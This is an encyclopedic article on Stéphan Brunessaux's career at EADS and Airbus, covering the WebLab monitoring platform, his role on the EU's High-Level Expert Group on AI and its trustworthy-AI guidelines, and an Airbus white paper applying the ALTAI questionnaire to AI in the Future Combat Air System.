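# Stéphan Brunessaux: career and work on artificial intelligence at Airbus

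## Career at EADS, Cassidian and Airbus Defence and Space

Stéphan Brunessaux is a French specialist in artificial intelligence who worked at the European aerospace group EADS, now Airbus, and became a senior expert in AI at Airbus Defence and Space, the group's military and space division. In 2010 he was working on software that helps analysts search public information for early signs of danger. From 2018 to 2020 he sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote ethics guidelines for AI. He also co-wrote a white paper on the responsible use of AI in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European project to link a new fighter aircraft with uncrewed aircraft and other military systems. His career is of interest because he served on the group that wrote these general guidelines and worked for a company whose military products make such guidelines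 hard to apply.

Readily available public sources do not give Brunessaux's education, his first job or the year he became a senior expert, so the dates of his career have to come from the affiliations on papers, slides and conference reports.

### Employers, titles and namesakes

A 2010 paper lists Brunessaux at EADS Defence and Security Systems in Val-de-Reuil, Normandy, and documents from 2020 list him at Airbus Defence and Space. EADS renamed its defence and security division Cassidian in September 2010. In January 2014 EADS took the name of its best-known subsidiary, Airbus, and merged Cassidian with its space business, Astrium, and with Airbus Military to form Airbus Defence and Space. The different company names are therefore not evidence that Brunessaux changed employer or that his duties stayed the same.

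Brunessaux's full title was Senior Expert in Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics, at Élancourt, west of Paris, according to *Stéphan Brunessaux*, an undated entry on the website of the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank to whose activities he had contributed. Aeromart Toulouse's *Romaric Redon*, a speaker's biography for an aerospace trade event, also describes Redon, a colleague with whom Brunessaux later wrote an article, as a senior expert in AI. Redon had led Airbus's AI research team and managed a data laboratory at Airbus Defence and Space. It remains unclear what rank the title denotes inside the company, or whether it comes with a team or a budget.

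An entry for "S. Brunessaux" in a bibliography could refer to Stéphan, Sylvie or Susie Brunessaux, so any search for his work needs to check first names. Sylvie Brunessaux, of Matra Cap Systèmes, a firm in the same Val-de-Reuil business park, wrote *Un système multi-agents pour la fusion de données en analyse d'images* with Lefèvre, Pollet and others. The paper describes a system for combining the results of image analysis. Susie Brunessaux, a data scientist at the telecoms laboratory Orange Labs, is listed in *Bulletin No 110* (2020), the journal of the French Association for Artificial Intelligence (AfIA), as a speaker at a conference that Stéphan Brunessaux co-chaired. His surname also appears as "Brunesseaux" in one byline in AfIA's *Bulletin No 111* (2021).

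### WebLab and the problem of too much public information

The 2010 paper is a joint work by five people. Emilien Bondu belonged both to EADS and to LITIS, a computer science laboratory in Normandy; Brunessaux belonged to EADS; Habib Abdulrab, Nathalie Chaignaud and Jean-Philippe Kotowicz were academics at LITIS. Their subject was *veille stratégique*, the continuous monitoring of a company's or an institution's surroundings for changes and threats. Here it rests on public-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of openly available information. (The usual English name, open-source intelligence, invites confusion with open-source software, which also plays a part in this story.)

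Bondu, Brunessaux and colleagues began *Plateforme et ontologie de scénarios pour l'aide à la veille stratégique* with the difficulties analysts faced. There was too much public information to collect by hand, partly because of the growth of online video, and collecting it all would have required fast connections, storage and time that are not generally available. The material came in incompatible forms: web pages, news feeds, wikis, blogs, forums and social networks. Much of it was unreliable or contradictory, so someone had to cross-check it before it was useful.

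Software existed for many of these tasks, but developers had written each tool separately, with its own internal model of the data, and one tool could rarely use the results of another. An analyst who wanted a translator, a search engine and a program for recognising names had to learn all three and transfer the results between them, or pay for custom development.

WebLab was EADS's answer. It is an open-source software platform for joining separate tools that process text, images, audio and video, and it has three layers:

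- **WebLab Core** is the technical base. It supplies a common document format, written in XML, a standard way of marking up data so that different programs can read it. A text, an image, a sound recording and a video all take the same outward form.
- **WebLab Services** are the individual tools. Each sits behind an adapter with a standard interface. A program that detects languages and a program that extracts names both use an interface called "Analyser", and the rest of the system can call either in the same way.
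- **WebLab Applications** are what the analyst sees: a web portal made up of small windows, each giving access to one or more of the services, which the analyst can arrange to suit the job.

The path of a single web page shows how the layers work together. Suppose an analyst follows a Spanish regional newspaper that publishes a page about a strike at a port. The story is invented, but the steps and programs are those in the paper.

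A collection service, built for instance on the website copier HTTrack, downloads the page. A conversion service, which may use the text-extraction program Tika, then turns it into a WebLab document in XML. Every later service can work from this document, whether the original was a web page, a PDF or a film.

The analysis services then process the document. One identifies the language as Spanish, another adds a translation, and a third, such as the text-processing system GATE, picks out the names of the port and the trade union. Each service adds its results to the document as annotations in RDF, a standard for statements that software can interpret, using shared vocabularies for items such as author, title and language. Later services can build on these annotations. Finally, an indexing service, based for instance on the search library Lucene, makes the page searchable so that the analyst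 can find it through the portal. A central program calls the services in the right order, passes the document from one to the next and spreads the load among them.

With a common format, each tool needs one adapter instead of a separate link to every other tool. An organisation could also start with a free component and later replace it with a better commercial one without rebuilding the rest, and it could run extra copies of a service, at different sites if necessary, as the volume of material grew. The drawback is that someone has to write an adapter for every new tool, although Bondu and colleagues noted that many already existed.

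The paper supported the design with examples of applications that processed several thousand web pages a day and with VITALAS, a research project in which the platform indexed several million images. Those figures show that WebLab could handle large volumes of data, but they do not measure the accuracy of the translations or the extracted names. They also do not address the analyst's third difficulty, deciding what to believe, which the paper left to people.

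### Scenarios for detecting early signs of threats

The paper's second proposal concerned "weak signals", a term from the management theorist Igor Ansoff, which the paper defined as early signs of a change or a threat. An experienced analyst often recognises such a sign because it fits a pattern they know but have never written down. Bondu and colleagues wanted to record these patterns in a form a computer could use.

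Their method used scenarios, which were experts' models of situations that might arise, linked by arrows from causes to effects that never formed a loop. In the port example, an analyst might draw an arrow from "strike at the port" to "fuel shortage" and another from there to "unrest in the city". Some scenarios would record how past crises had unfolded, so that the system could detect a repetition, and others would record an expert's hunches about the future.

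Every situation in a scenario has one of three states: it has happened, it has not happened, or nobody knows. The expert also attaches conditions to it, such as who is involved, where it takes place, or what level an indicator must reach. To keep these conditions unambiguous, the expert picks people, places and organisations from public databases instead of typing free text. The team used DBpedia, with more than two million concepts, and GeoNames, with about 6.5 million geographical ones. A port therefore has the same identity in the scenario and in every document, however a journalist spells its name.

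The drawing tool relied on an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines for software which kinds of things exist and how they can relate. The ontology had 32 classes of object and 46 properties, in two levels. The lower level was fixed and held the general notions of scenario, situation and condition. The upper level could be extended, for example with a condition that a certain type of event has occurred, with its actor and its target. Because the drawing tool depended only on the fixed level, a developer could add a new kind of condition without rewriting the tool.

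In use, the scenarios formed a cycle with the WebLab processing chain:

1. The expert draws a scenario.
2. The analyst consults it to decide what to collect next, for example more material on a situation that seems imminent.
3. WebLab's services analyse the new documents, with particular attention to the people and places in the scenario.
4. A further service checks whether a document satisfies any of the conditions.
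5. The system brings the matching documents to the analyst's notice.
6. The analyst reads them, decides what they mean and updates the scenario.

The analyst still had to choose the sources by hand, and the last step was entirely manual. This division was sensible because the system's inferences were crude. When it judged a situation automatically, it counted the situation as having happened once its causes had happened. If port strikes lead to fuel shortages only some of the time, a scenario with an arrow from one to the other will report shortages that do not exist. The paper describes no probabilities that would let an expert draw a weaker link, so the quality of the warnings would depend heavily on how well the expert chose the arrows.

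Bondu and colleagues had built the drawing tool, the ontology and the services that compare documents with scenarios, but they reported no trial with working analysts. They gave no count of threats found, missed or wrongly announced, and no comparison with monitoring without scenarios, so it is unknown how often the warnings would have been right. Their statement that the method improves the detection of weak signals is therefore a design goal. They next planned services to evaluate indicators using sources such as the CIA's *World Factbook*, and they thought it worth studying how software might suggest scenarios by itself.

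### Brunessaux's part in WebLab and VIRTUOSO

Brunessaux is the second of the paper's five authors, and the paper does not specify what each contributed. It credits WebLab to an EADS department called Information Processing, Control and Cognition, which had by then been developing the platform for five years through a series of research and operational projects, including WebContent. According to *WebContent*, a project page by the Grenoble research team HADAS, that project ran from 2006 to 2009 under the French atomic energy commission (CEA), had an EADS company among its twenty or so partners, and also took strategic monitoring as its first application. The evidence supports describing Brunessaux as co-author of a paper that describes and extends WebLab, but not as the platform's inventor or head.

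The European Union project VIRTUOSO developed WebLab further. It ran from May 2010 to June 2013 on a budget of €11.45 million, of which the EU paid €8 million, according to *Versatile Information Toolkit for End-Users Oriented Open-Sources Exploitation* (2015), a set of slides on the finished project. CEA coordinated fifteen partners. The slides list one of them as "Airbus D&S", the company's newer name, which did not exist until six months after the project ended.

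VIRTUOSO addressed the problem described in the 2010 paper, but for professional investigators and intelligence staff. The partners studied how these users could add new tools to the ones they already use, and under what technical and legal conditions. More than 200 people took part in workshops, and over 50 organisations followed the project, including EU bodies such as the border agency Frontex. The partners concluded that no single product would suit everyone, and that users needed a common framework from which each could build a different system.

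WebLab fitted that conclusion well. VIRTUOSO built its demonstrator on two open-source platforms, WebLab and a Thales system called ING, which supplied components for decision support. The exchange format, adapters and portal windows follow the pattern of the 2010 paper. The VIRTUOSO slides also mention a full analysis of privacy and ethics, and they list "end-user endorsement" among the results but include no test figures to support it. Software from Brunessaux's employer was central to VIRTUOSO, but his name does not appear in the slides, and his own role in the project, if he had one, is undocumented.

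### Airbus Defence and Space, 2020–2021

By 2020 Brunessaux was publicly representing Airbus in the French AI community. That summer he co-chaired APIA, the national conference on practical applications of AI, with Amal El Fallah-Seghrouchni of Sorbonne Université. He explained in his report for AfIA that the conference always pairs an academic with someone from industry and replaces one of them each year, so nobody serves more than two years in a row. The meeting took place online because of the pandemic, and its nine papers ranged from forecasting firefighters' call-outs to detecting attacks on connected cars.

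In July 2020, he and Redon published a two-page article on AI at Airbus in AfIA's *Bulletin No 109*. They wrote that the company had moved beyond pilot projects to large-scale use in predictive maintenance, satellite image analysis and intelligence work. They thought safety-critical uses still needed new methods, algorithms and architectures before anyone could guarantee trustworthy AI. They said the future products that depended on such guarantees included single-pilot airliners, autonomous flight in cities, and FCAS. Both were Airbus employees describing their own company, and the article does not separate Brunessaux's opinions from Redon's or from those of Airbus.

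On 8 October 2020 he spoke at the association's fifth industrial forum, also online. Brunessaux (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence @ Airbus Defence and Space*, divided the division's technical work into four areas:

- **Computer vision** covers the interpretation of images and video, including the recognition of objects and the restoration of poor pictures.
- **Pattern recognition and anomaly detection** looks for regularities in data, and for departures from them, for instance in measurements taken over time.
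- **Natural language understanding and processing** includes conversational assistants, sentiment analysis and the extraction of knowledge from text, the task that WebLab's analysis services had performed ten years earlier.
- **Decision making** takes in mission planning, scheduling, robotics and autonomy, with swarming as one of the examples.

Most of the uses on the slide were in space and flight operations: processing the data satellites collect, monitoring the condition of spacecraft, planning missions, and guidance and navigation.

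On another slide, Brunessaux listed eleven committees under the heading "Examples of Airbus DS representation in AI committees". Four are European: the Expert Group, a working group on AI at the aviation standards body EUROCAE, an expert group of the aerospace and defence trade association ASD, and a task force of the European Organisation for Security. One is American, the G-34 committee on AI in aviation at the standards organisation SAE. The German standards institute DIN and the British Business Federation Authority have one each. The other four are French: the Manifest for Artificial Intelligence, a working group of the land-defence manufacturers' association GICAT, the data science and AI hub of the Systematic cluster in the Paris region, and the industrial college of AfIA. Other documents confirm that Brunessaux personally sat on the Expert Group, but the slide does not establish that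 he sat on the other ten.

The forum, on data protection, law and AI, drew 70 participants over the day. Brunessaux spoke for Airbus at the closing round table, alongside speakers from IBM and two smaller French firms, Ardans and Mondeca. The report in AfIA, which he co-signed, summarises the legal talks at some length but covers the round table in one sentence and does not include his remarks.

A year later he was still at Airbus Defence and Space. AfIA's *Bulletin No 114* (October 2021) lists that affiliation beside the report on the 2021 APIA conference that he signed with Céline Rouveirol of Université Paris 13. According to the bulletin's introduction, the conference chairs write these reports, which is consistent with the two-year rule. Among other topics, the report discusses whether AI is reliable enough for critical systems. The bulletin establishes his affiliation only as of October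 2021, and whether he still works there is an open question.

In December 2025, the French defence procurement agency awarded Airbus Defence and Space a contract worth up to €50 million to build AI into the armed forces' weapon, information, communication and cybersecurity systems (Kozlowskyj, *Airbus's AI Contract with the French Military*, 2025). In May 2026, Airbus signed a partnership with the French AI company Mistral that gives it access to Mistral's products and researchers for its aircraft, helicopter, defence and space businesses (Euronews, *Airbus and BMW strike deals with France's Mistral*, 2026).

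## The European Commission's expert group on AI, 2018–2020

Brunessaux's best-documented public role outside Airbus was his seat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). In April 2018 the Commission published an AI strategy that aimed to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. Governments and private bodies were already producing many sets of AI principles, and companies operating across the EU could not easily tell which to follow. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Commission wanted independent experts to build on this work and turn it into practical guidance.

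The European Commission originally planned a group of up to 30 members. Its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* was open to individuals acting independently in the public interest, individuals representing an interest shared by several organisations, and organisations, which would name their own representatives. Officials looked for expertise in AI or a related field, such as law, ethics or economics, and for a balance of interests. They chose 52 members, 30 men and 22 women, from about 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. Members were not paid for their work.

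### Brunessaux's seat

Brunessaux was not one of the group's original 52 members. A blog's copy of the Commission's member page, *europa.eu AI* (2018), last updated on 20 July 2018, lists neither him nor Airbus. The official member list in AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, includes "Stéphan Brunessaux, Airbus". Between the two lists, the members from BMW, the network company Sigfox and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch had left, and Brunessaux and a representative of the consumer body ANEC had joined. Breton (2022) told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* that the Commission filled vacancies from a reserve list, where possible with people of similar background.

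He probably represented Airbus in the group rather than serving in a personal capacity. His October 2020 slides presented the group as an example of Airbus representation, and *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, a white paper he co-wrote with Azzano, Boria and others, mentions "one representative from Airbus" among the experts. The company's name in the member list is weaker evidence, since the list also gives affiliations for academics. Readily available records do not give his formal category of membership, any working group he joined or any statement he made about the group's work. EU Monitor's copy of the Commission's register, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), shows no formal subgroups, although members divided some tasks among themselves.

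Smuha reports that every member signed the final guidelines and that nobody used the right to attach a dissenting opinion, which implies that Brunessaux signed too. But members endorsed the document as a whole and did not necessarily agree with every statement in it, so no single passage is evidence of his own opinion.

### From a draft to the guidelines

The group met nine times in person before it finished the guidelines, and its draft drew more than 500 comments in a six-week consultation. Many commenters thought the draft blurred the line between obeying the law and behaving ethically, so a small legal task force reviewed the text. Under the final version, published on 8 April 2019, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical, and robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a well-meant system can still cause harm by accident. The guidelines are voluntary, but existing law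 applies whether or not a company adopts them.

The group published a separate definition of AI on the same day. According to the draft, AI systems pursue a complex goal by perceiving their environment, interpreting data, reasoning about it and deciding on the best action. The definition covers machine learning, planning, search, knowledge representation and robotics, so it is broad enough to include the scenario software in Brunessaux's 2010 paper.

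The guidelines begin with four principles, which the group drew from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law:

- **Respect for human autonomy:** technology must not diminish or override the worth that every person has.
- **Prevention of harm:** an AI system should neither cause harm nor make it worse.
- **Fairness:** this applies to how people develop and use a system as well as to its results.
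- **Explicability:** developers should be open about a system's purpose and abilities, and the people it affects should be able to get an explanation of its decisions as far as possible.

The draft had a fifth principle, beneficence, or doing good. Members disagreed strongly about it, and it is absent from the final four.

These principles can conflict. Openness about how a system works can help someone misuse it, and finding and correcting bias may clash with protecting personal data. Some methods that make a decision easier to explain also make it less accurate. The group said developers should record such trade-offs and should not go ahead with a system in its proposed form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

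The group derived seven requirements from the four principles. The engineering questions in the table are adapted from the draft's assessment list, except the one on energy, which is an added illustration.

| Requirement | What it covers | An engineering question |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People's ability to make informed choices and to supervise the system | Does a self-learning system have a "stop button"? |
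| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, accuracy, reliability and fall-back plans | What happens if the system fails, and has the team tested its fall-back plan? |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, the quality of data and access to it | How can users withdraw their consent? |
| Transparency | Traceability, explanation and honest communication | How did the team gather and select the training data? |
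| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unfair bias, accessibility and the involvement of those affected | Which definition of fairness applies, and how does the team measure it? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Effects on the environment, society and democracy | How much energy does the system use? |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm and redress | Can an auditor trace a decision back to its inputs? |

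### How ALTAI works

The group wrote an assessment list so developers could check a system against these requirements. In July 2020 the list became ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence.

The questions on human oversight in the AI HLEG draft covered whether people could take control at each stage, whether the system had a stop button, how the team would find and fix problems with its autonomy, and who in the organisation was responsible for checking all this. A team could not answer any of them with a general promise to "keep humans in control". If its software chose which places a satellite photographs, for example, the team would answer the stop button question by deciding who may halt the software, what happens if the radio link is down, and which schedule the satellite follows afterwards.

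The questions about transparency were equally specific. Developers of a system that learns from data had to document how they gathered and selected the data for training and testing, and whether they trained it on personal data. Developers of a system that follows hand-written rules had to document how they programmed it and which test cases they used. Both groups had to record the system's decisions and the different decisions it would have made in other cases, such as for another group of people.

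The group had planned to adapt the list to four uses, none of them military: medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. It ran out of time, so it published a general list in April 2019 and tested it publicly from June to December. According to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, more than 350 stakeholders took part through a survey, interviews and an online forum. The group then released the revised list, ALTAI, as a document and a prototype web tool.

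The count of 131 questions belongs to the 2019 trial list, though Airbus documents have used it for both that list and the final ALTAI. Azzano and colleagues give the figure for the "initial assessment list" and then describe the final ALTAI as a later, separate document, without giving a number of questions for it.

ALTAI is a voluntary self-assessment, so its value depends on the honesty and competence of the team completing it. The draft warned against treating the list as a box-ticking exercise and noted that no such list could be complete.

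### The recommendations and autonomous weapons

In June 2019 the group published 33 policy and investment recommendations. These were for EU institutions and governments, whereas the guidelines were for people who build or use AI. They covered people and society, the private sector, the public sector, and research, according to WiredGov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The group also urged the EU to consider binding rules, including compulsory traceability, audits and checks before use for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. A follow-up report in July 2020 applied the recommendations to public services, healthcare, and manufacturing and connected devices, again leaving out defence.

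The group's guidelines listed the development of lethal autonomous weapons as a "critical concern", alongside the tracking of individuals and AI systems that conceal what they are. Its recommendations called on EU member states to take part in international talks on restricting such weapons, and invited scientists and AI experts to join the debate on a possible moratorium on developing offensive ones, according to COMECE's *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges*. COMECE represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU.

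Press coverage made this position sound firmer. In Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues*, the experts "speak out against" lethal weapons. Supporting a debate on a possible moratorium is weaker than supporting a ban, and COMECE's summary limits the moratorium to offensive weapons. The group left open how much autonomy a combat system should have and how a pilot should supervise it.

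### The dispute over industry influence

The most detailed criticism of the guidelines came from one of the members, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He told the journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. After several workshops they proposed four examples:

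- research on autonomous weapons
- the scoring of citizens
- automated identification of people by facial recognition
- AI systems that operate in disguise.

Metzinger said industry members then pushed to remove the term. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Metzinger (2019) had already called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" in slides from March 2019.

Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also objected to the group's make-up. She pointed out that the software company SAP was linked to it through an employee, a lobby association and the chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. No academic specialist in data protection was a member. Klöver and Fanta counted four experts in ethics and 23 members from companies, or 26 including lobby associations, which was half the group. They mentioned Airbus as one of the companies, but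 not among those who had pressed for the deletions.

The Commission does not dispute the number of company members. Breton put the final membership at 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. He argued that the group's two main tasks went well beyond ethics, and that the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. These reasons for including companies do not explain why they needed almost half the seats.

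Smuha defended the group on procedural grounds, arguing that it adopted its documents by consensus, so no bloc could impose its views, and that members often did not divide by type of employer on the most controversial points. Independent evidence supports this. According to Klöver and Fanta, a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or escapes human control, was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to resign over it. One of the two people who wrote the red lines also worked for a company.

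However, Smuha's argument does not rebut Metzinger's account of the red lines. Her examples of mixed divisions were about other issues, long-term risks and the principle of beneficence. A consensus rule also makes it easier for a determined minority to keep a phrase out.

Metzinger's claim that nothing non-negotiable remained is too strong, though. Under the final guidelines, some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and a system should not go ahead when no acceptable trade-off exists. But the guidelines omit the earlier list of specific forbidden uses, so each developer has to judge whether a project is acceptable, and one with a commercial interest in it may be lenient.

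More broadly, he accused companies of "ethics washing", meaning that they prolong ethical debate to delay regulation. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported his call for universities to take over the debate from industry. Yet in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. The group called for binding rules two months later, which counts against the view that the whole exercise was a substitute for law, whatever individual companies hoped.

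### Influence on the AI Act

The Commission endorsed the guidelines' seven requirements on the day they were published. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, used the same idea of trustworthy AI in principles that 42 countries adopted. Several people had served on both the Commission's and the OECD's expert groups. Turning the guidelines into EU law caused disagreement. After the Commission published its plans for regulation in February 2020, two of its expert group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

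The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, cites the 2019 guidelines in its preamble and repeats their seven requirements as non-binding principles. Several also correspond to the Act's binding duties for "high-risk" systems, which include human oversight, accuracy, robustness, data governance and record-keeping. Environmental well-being is left largely to voluntary codes. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

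The Act regulates much of what Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to rule out. It bans certain kinds of social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot. It does not cover autonomous weapons, the remaining item on their list, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

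## The white paper on AI in Europe's Future Combat Air System

The French and German governments started FCAS, and Spain joined later. They planned a new piloted fighter that would fly alongside drones called remote carriers. An "Air Combat Cloud" would combine data from aircraft and other military systems in real time and use AI to help analyse it. Airbus was the main German contractor, working with Dassault Aviation of France and Indra of Spain. The project was still in its early stages when Brunessaux and his colleagues wrote about it. France and Germany gave up the joint fighter in June 2026.

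In 2019 Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute for communication and information processing, set up the FCAS Forum, an expert panel to propose ethical and legal "guard rails" for FCAS. The panel first met that September and had 17 members at its public launch in May 2020, according to Janes' *Airbus launches ethics panel for FCAS/SCAF technologies*. Aviation Today (2020) reported that the members came from Airbus, two German ministries, foundations, universities and think tanks. The founders called the panel independent, and its members were unpaid. However, the panel's website, *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, listed 16 members, three of whom worked for Airbus.

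The panel's aim was "ethics by design": engineers would receive ethical and legal requirements alongside the technical ones from the start.

### Authorship and date

Nine people at Airbus Defence and Space, including Brunessaux, wrote *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS* as a contribution to the forum's debate. The byline describes them all as engineers, although one, Florian Keisinger, was also Airbus's campaign manager for FCAS and a member of the panel. The names are in alphabetical order, and the paper does not indicate who wrote which part. Brunessaux had sat on the expert group that produced ALTAI, the questionnaire the paper applies, but it is not known whether he proposed using it or took part in the trial.

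The online text is undated. It mentions the end of the expert group in July 2020, and the forum discussed the paper as work in progress on 30 April 2021, so the authors wrote it between those dates. A later bibliography by the European Defence Agency gives 2024, which is too late. The online text is a shortened version of a much longer paper, which was meant for the forum's own use and does not appear to be public.

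### Levels of human control

Azzano and colleagues asked how the ethical and legal consequences of using AI in war would change the engineering of FCAS. Much of their answer depends on how far people take part in decisions. They distinguished three levels, which an invented example of a drone that finds an enemy radar can illustrate:

- **Human in the loop:** a person decides and acts. The drone reports the radar, and the pilot decides whether to attack it.
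- **Human on the loop:** the system decides and acts, while a person watches and can step in. The drone attacks unless the pilot stops it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system decides and acts, and nobody can intervene.

The white paper calls for "meaningful human control", either in the loop or on the loop, at the most important points in the design. This phrase is common in the debate on autonomous weapons and means that people keep real, informed influence over the use of force. Its exact meaning is disputed, and the white paper acknowledges that it still had to be defined for FCAS.

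A person who may intervene also needs time to do so. In the forum's April 2021 discussion, one participant called it very unrealistic to allow a pilot 30 seconds for a decision, since three to five seconds was more usual (FCAS Forum, *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting*, 2021). A pilot supervising several drones could be nominally on the loop and still miss an error. Others replied that a well-designed system could give the operator more time by collecting and processing information earlier and taking over most of the flying.

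Airbus (2023) later described a division of labour in which AI recommends the best action and a human validates it. This gives the operator meaningful control only if they have enough information to reject a bad recommendation.

### Eight uses of AI

The authors chose eight uses of AI as a representative selection:

| Use | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Mission planning and execution | Plan a mission and revise the plan during the flight |
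| Target detection, recognition and identification | Find possible targets and work out what they are |
| Situational awareness | Combine data into a shared picture of the battle |
| Flight guidance, navigation and control | Steer aircraft, including swarms |
| Threat assessment and aiming analysis | Analyse threats and help aim weapons |
| Cyber security and resilience | Detect anomalies and hostile activity in networks |
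| Operator training | Help train the people who run the system |
| Reduced life cycle cost | Analyse data on production, maintenance and logistics |

They considered the last three relatively uncritical from an ethical point of view, but thought some of the others could become critical if people misused them or controlled them too loosely. They did not think the uses could be strictly divided into harmless and dangerous, because the uses depend on one another. For example, an error in the shared picture of the battle would carry over into the mission plan.

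The rating for cyber security depends heavily on whether the system can retaliate. The European Defence Agency's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025) describes an AI system that responds to a cyberattack by striking back at the source, which could damage power plants or life-support systems unconnected to the attack. The FCAS version only detects hostile activity, so it is much less risky as long as nobody gives it the power to retaliate.

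### The trial of ALTAI

Azzano and colleagues tried ALTAI on target detection, recognition and identification. In military usage, detection means noticing an object, recognition means determining its general type, such as a truck, and identification means determining the exact model. They used only the chapters on two of ALTAI's seven requirements, transparency and accountability, and found about 90% of the questions "totally applicable". They also wrote comments and recommendations for each question, but the public version omits these and does not list the remaining questions.

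*The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), the FCAS Forum's slides for its April 2021 meeting, reproduces five ALTAI questions. At the meeting the forum also considered a case for a demonstration, in which an aircraft searches for the SA-22 Greyhound, an air defence vehicle built on a heavy four-axle truck. The vehicle carries 12 missiles, can be ready for action within five minutes, and fires four to six seconds after acquiring a target. The answers to the ALTAI questions are not public, but applying three of the questions to this vehicle gives an idea of what answering them would require.

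One question is whether users learn the purpose, criteria and limitations of the system's decisions. A screen that showed only "SA-22, 80%" would not give them this information. The software might confuse an SA-22 vehicle with a construction truck, and the enemy might cover the SA-22 with a tarpaulin or fold its equipment away for transport. The operator would need to know which features the software relied on, under what conditions it is unreliable, and what the 80% measures.

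Participants disagreed about this last point when the forum saw a first version of the demonstration in October 2021. According to the minutes by the FCAS Forum (2021), some thought 80% was high and others thought it was low. One legal comment was that the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may shoot, will never set a percentage, and that the person who acts has to be sure and is legally responsible.

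Another question is whether the developer continuously surveys users on whether they understand the system's decisions. This question also applies to a combat aircraft, but a pilot with a few seconds to decide cannot fill in a form as a website visitor can. Airbus would instead have to test pilots in simulators, interview them after flights, and compare what they believed with what the software had calculated.

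A third question is whether independent auditors can examine the system. To reconstruct an attack, an auditor would need the sensor images, the software version, and records of what the screen showed and what the operator did. The system would have to store all of these and protect them from the enemy. Governments would also have to find auditors who are allowed to see secret data but do not depend on Airbus or the air force.

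### How much the trial established

The white paper's summary reports "full applicability of ALTAI". This is too strong, because the trial covered two of seven requirements for one of eight uses, and about a tenth of the questions were not fully applicable. The slides more accurately describe ALTAI as "partially applied". The five requirements left for later include human oversight and technical robustness, which are especially important for a system that helps decide what to attack.

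A question can apply to a system that fails it. For example, the question of whether outsiders can audit a weapon applies even if the answer is no. The 90% therefore measures how well the questionnaire fits the system and is not evidence that the system is trustworthy.

ALTAI is a general list, so it was likely to fit anyway. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, tried it on a driver-assistance system and also found it largely applicable, although they thought developers could disregard some parts on human agency and transparency. They recommended adapting the list to particular fields. At the FCAS Forum's April meeting, a participant objected that the questionnaire applied just as much to Facebook as to autonomous driving, so nobody could derive an "ethics by design" from it. The participant suggested studying each use in detail, with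 pilots present, and turning the results into definite requirements for engineers. Azzano and colleagues left open whether ALTAI needed an extension for defence.

The assessors worked for the company that was building the system, and there is no sign that an outsider checked their result. ALTAI is normally used for self-assessment, and the authors presented the trial as a first step that the engineers responsible for target recognition should repeat. The trial supports the modest conclusion that a civilian questionnaire can raise useful design questions about a military system while there is still time to act on them.

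### The case for caution and the case for a ban

The white paper listed several unsolved problems. Faster decisions might escalate a conflict, because each side would see its opportunity to act shrinking. An enemy could mislead even very good algorithms with traditional deception. Political leaders might give AI-generated analyses too much authority, and people might not be able to follow the reasoning behind them. The designers also had to decide what an armed drone should do if it lost its data link or came across a target nobody had planned for.

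Azzano and colleagues expected at least another decade of debate on autonomous weapons before any binding international rules. Until then, they argued, engineers should take a "conservative attitude" to autonomy in weapons and keep to the safety and reliability principles of aviation. They thought individual functions would almost inevitably become more autonomous, but that an informed and accountable operator could still control the system as a whole.

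If software finds the targets, identifies them and recommends an attack, the operator may control the final step but have little basis for refusing it. *Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages*, an article critical of military AI, asks whether human control can involve more than pressing a green or red button at the last second. It describes the "responsible AI" language of armed forces and arms companies as a way of evading the question.

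Other critics want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons. They include some states and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. According to the October 2021 minutes of the UN-sponsored talks on conventional weapons in Geneva, some countries wanted a binding ban and others wanted no further rules, and the talks could decide only by consensus. France and Germany had proposed a compromise that June, under which states would give up lethal weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command and allow other weapons with autonomous functions only under conditions such as sufficient human control.

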